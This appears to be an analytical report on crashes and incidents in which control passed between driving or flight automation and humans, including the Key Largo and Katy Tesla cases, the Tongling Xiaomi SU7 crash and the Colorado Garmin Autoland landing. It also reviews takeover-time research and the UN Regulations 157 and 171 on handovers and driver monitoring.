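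The plaintiffs also relied on public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who had said in 2016 that automatic braking would probably work better with Autopilot on than off. McGee believed this too, but there was no evidence that he had heard Musk's statement, and he said Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy the car.

### The verdict and the appeal

Bloom's June 2025 ruling let the main claims go to trial. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so Tesla could still blame the driver but not the people suing.

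*Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, dates the verdict to 1 August 2025. According to the Expert Institute, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

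The percentages divide fault, not control, so a jury could accept that McGee controlled the car's speed throughout and still hold Tesla partly responsible for a design that made it easier for him to look away. The percentages also don't show whether the jurors thought the emergency braking was still active, or which of the alleged defects persuaded them.

Tesla asked for judgment in its favour or a new trial. Besides its arguments about the driver, it complained that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Musk, other crashes and its handling of the car's data. It said the court had already rejected the accusation that it withheld or destroyed data in bad faith. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported.

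Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other industry groups joined, supports Tesla by arguing that ordinary consumers who were steering and accelerating, and so overriding the driver assistance, would not expect the car to "retake control". The argument is persuasive about the accelerator, since most drivers expect a car to obey the pedal, but less so about steering, because the software was still steering while McGee had a hand on the wheel.

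In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging the court to set the verdict aside.

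### Katy: the accelerator pressed to the floor

The second crash happened at about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, in daylight and on a dry road. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives the agency's preliminary findings. The car was a 2025 Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can make turns and follow a route but is still a Level 2 system. It was on Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit that ends at a junction where drivers must turn right.

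Data from the car indicate that the driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car went straight through the junction, left the road and hit a house at more than 70 mph. Martha Avila, 76, died in her home. The driver, Michael Butler, 44, had minor injuries.

Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that Butler said he was making a food delivery, turned FSD on while changing the music on the car's touchscreen, and then "passed out". Authorities found no alcohol in his system. Nobody pressed the brake in the last minutes before the crash. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said that the car reached 73 mph and that the accelerator was still down after the impact.

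The pedal data cannot confirm or refute Butler's claim, because the reading would be the same whether he pushed the pedal deliberately, mistook it for the brake or lost consciousness with his foot on it. A pedal that stays down after a collision is consistent with either an unconscious driver or a panicked one. The software treats any press as the driver's command, so if Butler did pass out, it let an unconscious driver's foot set the car's speed.

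When the NTSB published these findings on 15 July, it had not determined the probable cause, and it did not address whether Butler had lost consciousness. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has also opened an investigation. On 1 July, prosecutors charged Butler with one count of manslaughter. In mid-July he was in jail with bond set at $150,000 and a court date of 10 August, according to Covering Katy's *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*. Avila's family has sued Butler and Tesla.

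### Engaged, overridden or disengaged

Accounts of the Katy crash use three different words for the same event in the car's data. The NTSB used two of them in one paragraph, writing that the driver had "engaged" FSD at the time of the crash and that he "manually overrode" it beforehand. The two statements are consistent if the driver took over only the speed and FSD otherwise stayed on.

Elluswamy also said Butler "manually overrode" the system. He did not mention that it was engaged, so a reader could easily think the software had stopped doing anything. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* uses the same verb but calls the system Autopilot, the name of Tesla's older package.

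Engadget changed the meaning of the NTSB's findings by reporting that the acceleration had "disabled" FSD and that this contradicted local authorities, who had said the system was engaged. The findings do not contradict the authorities. The AZB's *Tesla Crash* reports that pressing the pedal had automatically disengaged FSD and that the NTSB had concluded the driver caused the crash, although the Board had reached no conclusion about the cause. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) avoids the problem in its headline, which describes the driver's use of the pedal but not the state of the software.

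The difference between "disengaged" and "overridden" matters most for the steering. If FSD had disengaged, Butler alone was responsible for turning right at the junction. If he had overridden only its speed control, the software may still have been steering, and investigators would need to find out why the car went straight on. The software may have tried to turn when the car was going too fast, or it may have stopped steering at some point as he pressed the pedal. The Key Largo evidence does not help here, because it concerned an older system and a pedal pressed no more than 20%. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not include what FSD was doing with the steering.

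### Spring 2021: a first account that did not hold

Early accounts of a crash can be wrong even about whether anyone was in the driver's seat. On 17 April 2021 a 2019 Tesla Model S left a residential road near Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing the 59-year-old owner and a 69-year-old passenger. Local officials said at first that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and the crash became known as one in which the car had been driving itself.

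Three weeks later, the NTSB (2021) released evidence against this. Footage from the owner's home security camera showed him getting into the driver's seat and the passenger getting in beside him. The car then travelled only about 550 feet before leaving the road, so there was very little time to change seats. Investigators also tested a similar car at the site. They could switch on the cruise control, but Autosteer was not available on that stretch of road, so the full Autopilot system could not have been working.

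The fire had destroyed the car's data storage device, so these first corrections came from a camera on the owner's house and a road test. Without the camera, the first account might have gone uncorrected for much longer. Investigators also sent the damaged restraint control module, which can record speed, acceleration and seat belt use, to the NTSB's laboratory.

### Why "engaged" does not mean "in control"

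Federal crash data raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because manufacturers are under order to report certain crashes if Level 2 software was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Counting only crashes in which the software was in use at impact would miss those in which it disengaged just before.

In the Key Largo crash, Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before the car hit the Tahoe, so the software was engaged under the 30-second rule but not at impact. For most of the last minute, the driver was setting the speed while the software steered, which neither classification shows.

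The 30-second window also includes crashes that happened after the software had stopped controlling the car. If a driver brakes, takes over completely and hits something 20 seconds later, the crash still falls within the window. At 62 mph, the car travels about a third of a mile in those 20 seconds, and the driver may have made several decisions of his own.

Such reports therefore identify crashes worth investigating, but their number is not a count of crashes that the software caused. A crash should stay on the list even if the driver had overridden the software, because the override may have covered only one function. To establish who had control at Katy, investigators need to know whether FSD was still sending steering commands in the last seconds before the crash, and whether the car was following them.

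## Tongling 2025: a warning to take over seconds before impact

On the night of 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, and caught fire. The three people on board, all university students, died. Software was driving the car until a few seconds before the crash, when it warned of an obstacle and the driver took over. If the manufacturer's data are right, the driver had control at impact but had held it for no more than about three seconds, whereas nobody has yet established what the software was still doing at impact in the Katy crash.

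### Xiaomi's timeline

The software, Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), is a Level 2 system unrelated to Tesla's Autopilot. On highways it manages speed, lane changes and ramps, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. Shen, a journalist at the Chinese news site Jiemian, reports that roadworks had closed part of the road and forced traffic into the opposite lane.

Xiaomi published some of the car's data within days. This timeline combines what KrASIA, Fortune (2025) and Carscoops reported from it.

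| Time | Event | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 minutes before the crash | Driver engages NOA | – |
| Later | Car issues alerts because the driver is apparently not holding the wheel | – |
| 22:44:24 | Car warns "Obstacle ahead" and begins braking | 116 km/h |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers 22° to the left and applies 31% brake pressure | – |
| Up to three seconds later | Car hits the barrier | 97 km/h |

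KrASIA reports that the car crashed three seconds after the driver took over, or about four seconds after the warning. Carscoops reports that the driver was still at the controls a second after taking over, so at least about two seconds passed between the warning and the crash. The warning described a hazard but did not explicitly tell the driver to take over, and a Level 2 car is not required to give that instruction.

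The SU7 also had automatic emergency braking, which did not activate. Xiaomi said it could not detect the obstacle, which the company called a water barrier, according to Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Kills Three* (2025). Water barriers are water-filled plastic barriers that road crews use to close lanes, although the object the car finally hit was concrete. NOA had therefore reacted to something that the emergency braking was not built to recognise. The car was the standard version, which has no lidar, according to TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data*.

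### An investigation without a public report

Almost all of these details come from Xiaomi, which had an interest in how people understood the crash. *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (Caixin Global, 2025) attributes even the time of the crash and the use of NOA to the company's statement. Xiaomi said it gave the data to the police on 31 March and had not had access to the car.

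The Tongling authorities set up a special investigation team but do not appear to have published its findings. The public in China usually cannot see road accident reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*. Without a report, outsiders cannot check the timeline or find out when the barrier came into view. The data Xiaomi released do not show where the driver was looking, or whether they expected the car to steer around the roadworks by itself.

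In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s because of a safety risk in their driver-assistance system. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the recall as a response to the fatal crash and attributes the deaths to a malfunction. The malfunction is the database's own classification, and no published official finding supports it.

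Two sets of Chinese rules followed in 2026. In January the industry ministry required mechanical releases on car doors, after people died trapped in burning Xiaomi cars in at least two crashes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that on 30 July China published the second set, GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect in July 2027. The standard sets requirements for how a car responds to hazards and interacts with its driver, and calls for outside organisations to run confirmatory tests. It would not have applied to the SU7, whose software was Level 2.

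### How much road the warning left

Researchers use the term "time budget" for the time between a warning and the collision, or whatever else the software cannot handle. At 116 km/h a car covers 32.2 metres a second. Hard braking on a dry road slows it by about 8 metres per second every second, so stopping takes 32.2² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 65 metres. Any distance beyond those 65 metres is available for reacting.

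| Time from warning to barrier | Distance at 116 km/h | Distance left for reacting | Longest reaction that still avoids the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 64 m | None | None |
| 3 seconds | 97 m | 32 m | 1.0 second |
| 4 seconds | 129 m | 64 m | 2.0 seconds |

The real car covered slightly less ground in the same time than these figures imply, because it was already slowing. In experiments, drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to take over. A driver who took that long at Tongling would have travelled 88 metres before braking. Even with four seconds of warning, the car would have hit the barrier at about 70 km/h. To stop in time, the driver would have needed a warning about 153 metres, or 4.7 seconds, before the barrier.

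The driver at Tongling took over within about a second of the warning, much faster than average. If the warning came four seconds before impact, full braking from the moment of takeover would have stopped the car short of the barrier. With three seconds, it is unclear whether the car would have stopped in time, and with two it would have hit at around 80 km/h. But the driver applied less than a third of full brake pressure, and the car lost only 19 km/h between the warning and the impact. It is hard to blame the driver for this, because they had one second to work out what the obstacle was and where the open lane went.

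### What the experiments measured

The average of 2.72 seconds comes from the largest analysis of such experiments, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). It combined 129 studies, which together reported 520 mean or median takeover times for different groups and conditions. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles.

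Much of that range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. The slowest mean, about 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. In another, people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found a mean of 1.14 seconds when the time budget was three seconds and 3.04 when it was seven. People apparently take longer when they have more time, so these times partly reflect how urgent the situation seemed. The one second at Tongling is close to what experiments with a similar time budget found.

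Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in three ways: they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, correlated conditions with times across studies, and combined both in one statistical model. All three methods associated longer takeover times with the following:

- holding a phone or other device
- doing a task that requires looking away from the road
- a less urgent situation
- not having met a takeover earlier in the experiment
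- a request that the driver can only see, or no request at all, instead of a sound or vibration

They found no consistent effect of age. Conditions with a longer mean also had a wider spread between drivers.

The spread of takeover times matters more for safety than the mean. Liang and colleagues note that the times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers taking far longer than average. In one experiment they cite, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Martens and Zhang point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that the 2019 analysis used means, while collisions are outliers. A car designed around 2.72 seconds would give many drivers too little time.

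### Touching the controls and understanding the traffic

Some studies treat a takeover as complete when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others use the first deliberate input, which Liang and colleagues generally define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure because the time people need to get their hands and feet in place varies little between situations, and the movement may be largely reflex.

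By either measure, the driver at Tongling had taken over within about a second. But a driver can turn the wheel 22 degrees without knowing whether the next lane is free, and awareness of the surrounding traffic may come after the first input. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, perhaps because they had to look around before choosing what to do.

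Estimates of how long people need to take over well are accordingly longer. According to one earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is not enough for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seems adequate. The UN rule for Level 3 systems also requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before it starts to stop by itself. At 116 km/h, a car travels 322 metres in ten seconds, so the SU7 would have had to recognise the barrier from that far away in the dark.

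### Why simulator results are only a rough guide

Almost all the studies in the 2019 analysis used driving simulators, where a crash hurts nobody and participants may expect something to happen soon. Many had only about 20 participants. The analysis left out studies that required a hand on the wheel, as many Level 2 systems do. It also measured how quickly people took over, but not how well.

Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds in real cars, based on 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. That is less than half the figure from the 2019 analysis, but it is not very reassuring, because manufacturers' records of this kind usually come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road. An ordinary owner who has used the software every day for months is unlike either a test driver or a volunteer in a simulator. The experiments are better evidence of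 what slows a takeover than of how long one will take on a real road.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

At Tongling the software detected the obstacle late. A US investigation of Tesla's FSD concerns whether the software may not detect how limited its visibility is. NHTSA opened it as a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

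FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software called a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the camera images are too poor and alert the driver in time to respond. A car can use its wipers against rain, but it cannot clear fog or dust from the air. On Air France 447, the computers detected the false speeds by comparing readings from three probes. A Tesla without radar has no other type of sensor to compare with its cameras, so the software has to assess the quality of the images from the images alone.

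NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

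Tesla started developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system also fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly, and is examining six more recent incidents.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, says the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. It asks how much time passes between the loss of visibility, the alert and any disengagement, and requests the software's detection threshold and its counts of false alarms and missed detections. A more sensitive threshold catches more bad conditions but also produces more false alarms, which drivers may learn to ignore.

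One of NHTSA's questions is why Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It asked for Tesla's reasons and any tests by 12 August. The takeover experiments suggest that the change made the alert less effective, because people respond faster to a sound than to a purely visual alert, but Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms. In October 2026 Digital Trends still listed EA26002 as an engineering analysis and mentioned no recall resulting from it.

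### Should a Level 2 driver need a warning?

Manufacturers can reply that a Level 2 driver has to watch the road constantly and so should not need a warning. This is a good answer for many crashes. NHTSA reviewed crashes involving Tesla's older Autopilot and found a pattern of avoidable ones in which an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. An attentive driver might also have seen the barrier at Tongling, although nobody has published how far away it was visible.

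Tesla's advertising makes the reply harder for the company to use. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post claiming that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this is accurate. A driver who believes the post has less reason to take over when visibility worsens. The agency also considers more than the driver's duty to supervise. In a separate investigation into traffic violations involving FSD, it is assessing whether drivers had a warning or enough time to respond.

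The reply also leaves out a difficulty that even a fully attentive driver has. Someone driving by hand brakes on seeing an obstacle, but someone supervising software does not know whether the software has detected it too, and normally it has. The driver can brake every time, which defeats much of the purpose of the system, or wait to see whether the car slows down. At 116 km/h, the car travels another 32 metres for each second the driver waits.

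## Rules and designs for explicit transfer, and the evidence for them

At Tongling, the car warned its driver of an obstacle but did not tell them to take over, and no rule required it to. Aviation has long prescribed what pilots say and hear when control is transferred. Road regulators now set similar requirements for cars, including how many seconds a driver gets to take over.

### Words and alarms in the cockpit

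Pilots learn a three-part exchange for passing control to each other. The pilot handing over control says "you have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first pilot says "you have the flight controls" again. The first pilot keeps flying until the reply comes, so there should be no moment when neither is flying.

Most of the evidence for announcing and acknowledging each transfer of control comes from flights on which pilots omitted this step. On Air France 447, the left-seat pilot announced that he was taking control, and his colleague took it back without saying so. The procedure also requires that the pilot or system handing over control can keep it until the other pilot acknowledges. The A330's autopilot had already disconnected when its alarm sounded, so the pilots could not acknowledge the handover first.

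The US certification rule for airliner autopilots, section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations, requires each pilot to have a disconnect button within reach while holding the controls. When the autopilot disengages, both pilots must get a visual and an audible warning that they cannot mistake for any other. The FAA revised the rule in 2006, twelve years after the Nagoya crash, and it now requires that an autopilot not create a hazard when a pilot pushes on the controls against it.

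The alarm requirement has a gap because it covers disengagement but not mode changes, which require only an indication. On Asiana 214, the autothrottle changed to HOLD without disengaging. Pilots also cannot learn from a disconnection alarm that the aircraft will now respond differently, which was the difficulty on Air France 447.

### Regulation 157: ten seconds, then the car stops

The most detailed rules on handing a car back to its driver are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). They cover Level 3 systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation. The version described here took effect in January 2023, and regulators have kept amending it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a supplement, proposed in July 2026, about how national authorities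 consult each other on approvals.

Before any handover, the car must check that the driver is available to take over. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two different signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. If it has not detected them, the car gives a warning, and after 15 seconds at most it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand".

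The timing of other requests depends on their reason. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must make the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For unexpected roadworks or bad weather, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The sequence is then the same.

| Time after the request begins | What the car must do |
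|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a picture of hands and a steering wheel, with a sound or vibration; suspend films and other entertainment on its screens; keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Make the warning stronger and include vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, begin to stop by itself with the hazard lights on |
| At a standstill | Switch the system off and keep it off until the driver restarts the car |

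The automatic stop is called a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car is designed to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of full braking on a dry road. It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. After a severe failure, it can begin the stop without waiting ten seconds.

Ten seconds is consistent with the more cautious estimates from the takeover experiments, but the car's sensors often cannot detect an obstacle that early. At 130 km/h a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The regulation requires a car approved for that speed to detect objects 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about four seconds. A driver who is asked to take over when a stationary car comes into range therefore has no more time than the driver at Tongling had.

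The regulation requires the system to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without relying on the driver, at any speed at which it operates. From 130 km/h, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes about 130 metres, which is within the 150 metres. The ten seconds apply when the car can keep driving safely while it waits. The stopping requirement is the largest difference from the SU7, whose emergency braking did not recognise the obstacle.

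The main weakness is that the car may stop in a motorway lane, where it is a hazard to the traffic behind it. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, but there may be no hard shoulder to move to.

### What counts as taking over

Regulation 157 requires more for a takeover than many experiments did, in which a hand on the wheel or a press of a button was enough. During a takeover request, holding the wheel ends the automation only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can also take over by steering firmly enough, by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by using a dedicated switch designed to prevent accidental presses.

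Under Regulation 157, pressing the accelerator with no hands on the wheel is not enough to take over from the software. The car may let the driver set the speed, but it must immediately issue a takeover request. At Key Largo, the driver controlled the speed while the software steered for more than a minute. Under the regulation, that division could have lasted only seconds before the driver took over completely or the car began to stop.

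When the automation ends, the car must not fall back to another system that keeps steering or holding the speed. A driver who cancels the automation gets steering and speed control back at once. An indicator always confirms this, and in most cases a sound does too. Emergency braking stays on. In cars approved under this regulation, these provisions rule out the silent, partial transfers that caused so much trouble in the accidents.

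As an exception, the car may weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. Both are hard to reconcile with the statement in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the system at any time. Ignoring a steering input makes sense if it would send the car into a lorry, but the software could be wrong about the lorry, just as MCAS acted on a danger that did not exist.

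### A record of who had control

Each car approved under Regulation 157 must keep a log from which investigators could answer many of the questions left open in the crashes on public roads. The log records when the system was switched on, when and how the driver switched it off, each takeover request and the reason for it, and each time the car suppressed a driver's input. Investigators must be able to read it through a standard connector after a serious crash. The manufacturer must also provide instructions for accessing the data, so investigators would not need the manufacturer to decode the data for them.

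The timestamps need only be accurate to within one second. At Tongling, the warning, the takeover and the steering input all fell within about a second, so such a log could not give the precise intervals between them. It would still give their order, because entries with the same timestamp must show which came first. It would not show what the driver believed. The Teslas at Key Largo and Katy would not have needed such a log even in a country that applies the regulation, because their systems were Level 2.

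### Do people notice mode displays?

Regulation 157 requires a symbol that shows when the system is driving, and a second indication that the driver can see while looking at the road, such as a light on the steering wheel's rim. For Level 2 systems, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires a status display that nobody could confuse with that of a more automated system in the same car.

The best evidence on whether people read such displays comes from aviation. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator that included awkward automation events. The pilots looked at speed, altitude and other basic flight data far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and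 often missed changes the automation made by itself.

Some pilots saw which mode was active but did not work out what the aircraft would do next. Similarly, the captain at Nagoya knew the mode but apparently not what it was doing to the stabilizer. A brighter symbol or a chime can help pilots notice a mode change, but it does much less to help them understand what the change implies.

Showing what the automation is about to do would address this more directly. Regulation 171 is a step toward this, because it requires a car's messages to encourage drivers to understand what the system is about to do. But it doesn't require testing whether drivers understand, and it states that no authority can guarantee that they read or understand the material supplied with the car. The pilots in the simulator were professionals trained on the aircraft type, so ordinary drivers are unlikely to do better with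 a similarly complex display.

### Checking hands and eyes

With a Level 2 system the driver is supposed to be supervising already, so Regulation 171 has no handover of responsibility. It relies on checking that the driver is watching. The 2024 text requires the car to monitor both hands and eyes, with these limits at speeds above 10 km/h:

| What the driver does | First alert, at the latest | Stronger alert, at the latest |
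|---|---|---|
| Takes both hands off the wheel | After 5 seconds, or 10 if still watching the road | 10 seconds later |
| Looks away from the road | After 5 seconds | 3 seconds later |

If the driver keeps looking away, the car must prompt them to take full control within five seconds of the stronger alert and begin to stop by itself within ten. The car may therefore take up to 18 seconds from when the driver looked away to begin stopping. At 100 km/h, it travels half a kilometre in that time.

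In the Tempe crash, an alert after five seconds would have sounded at about the moment the operator looked up anyway. Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, but it lets them choose the method. For a driver like her, who had been looking down repeatedly, that method would matter more than the five-second limit.

An eye check would also have been more useful at Key Largo than Tesla's steering-wheel sensor, for which one hand on the wheel was enough. But Regulation 171 keeps the partial override that caused the dispute in that case. The regulation is stricter about emergency braking. An active assistance system may not switch off or suppress it, whereas Uber's software disabled Volvo's emergency braking system.

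Testing organisations press carmakers to do more than the legal minimum. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, scores driver-assistance systems separately on how much they help and how well they keep the driver engaged. In its first ratings, in 2020, it counted only the lower score. Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement, so its good steering and speed control did little for its rating. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, assesses driver monitoring, alerts and whether the car locks drivers out of the system if they ignore the alerts. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor.

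### Whether alerts change behaviour

Alerts make people look up and hold the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) partly tested such alerts, in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Drivers followed another car for about half an hour before it swerved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The alerts had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

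These drivers had seen the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it. Regulation 171 acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Attention checks still have some use, since a driver looking at a phone would probably have done worse, but a camera pointed at the driver's face cannot be relied on to detect that a driver who is watching the road expects the car to act.

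Drivers can also learn what satisfies the check. In a 2024 study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings and typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which was enough to stop most warnings from escalating. The alerts changed behaviour, but a nudge shows only that the driver has noticed the alert. The study covered only 14 drivers and one type of car, so it can't establish how common this is.

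Eye tracking is harder to satisfy than a wheel sensor, but under Regulation 171 a driver may count as watching again after returning their gaze to the driving task for as little as 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers must require longer if the situation calls for it. A lock-out is a stronger deterrent because it takes away assistance the driver wants. The regulation requires one after repeated automatic stops, but it lasts only until the driver turns the car off and on again. At Key Largo, McGee had found a similar way around Tesla's lock-out by shifting into Park.

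Meanwhile, regulators are loosening the hands-on check. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, reports that in January a UN working party endorsed hands-off driving on motorways. The same rules let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The group considers this risky. A proposal from April, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let cars omit the hands-on request on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. Cars would then rely more on the eye check. The group's concern seems reasonable, since an eye check cannot show whether a driver will react, though having their hands on the wheel did not protect the drivers in the 2018 experiments either.

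### Colorado 2025: software takes over from a conscious crew

Software can also take control from people who may be unable to fly. Garmin, an American avionics company, designed its Autoland system for small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport, flies there, talks to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that it is available on more than 15 aircraft models.

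The system was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025, more than five years after its certification. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. It landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) notes that neither pilot was incapacitated.

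The fullest account is by The Air Current, an aviation news service. Buffalo River Aviation, which managed the aircraft, told the news service that the software engaged automatically when the cabin pressure fell too low. One Garmin feature begins an emergency descent when this happens, and Autoland engages if the descent mode stays on long enough. The pilots put on oxygen masks at once. According to the company, they then "consciously elected" to leave Autoland in control because the situation was complex, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

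The software therefore took control automatically, and the pilots then decided not to take it back. The headline of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* attributes the activation itself to the crew, although the article's text says that the systems engaged by themselves. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes the FAA as saying only that the system "was activated", without saying by whom. The NTSB said at the time that it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. The account of who decided what thus comes from the operator rather than from investigators, and the operator had an interest in presenting its crew's choice as deliberate.

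People outside the aircraft had worse information. The synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, which led to early reports that the pilots could not fly. A pilot and podcaster flying nearby recorded one of the crew. Niles reports in *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* that the crew could not switch from the emergency frequency to the controllers' normal one while Autoland was engaged. Someone else on the frequency told them they would have to cancel Autoland first.

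Garmin had spent little time on what a conscious pilot might want from Autoland and was more concerned that frightened passengers would touch the controls. The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. A supervising pilot would not learn from the manual that the system cannot abandon a landing and go around, which is important to know when deciding whether to leave Autoland on.

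Garmin and the FAA accepted lower reliability than airliner landing systems need, because a small aircraft without a working pilot would probably crash otherwise. That reasoning does not apply when two trained pilots are conscious. The pilots' choice may still have been right, because lack of oxygen impairs judgement and a pilot affected by it can feel perfectly well. For this reason, a reader commenting on Niles's article argued that pilots should not be able to cancel the system easily. One safe landing is not enough evidence to choose between that approach and a design that gives a conscious crew its radios back.

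### The UK's user-in-charge

A clear technical handover does not settle who is responsible for what the vehicle does. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car the legal role of "user-in-charge". While an authorised system is driving, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible instead. The user-in-charge still has duties such as insuring the car, and must respond to a takeover request.

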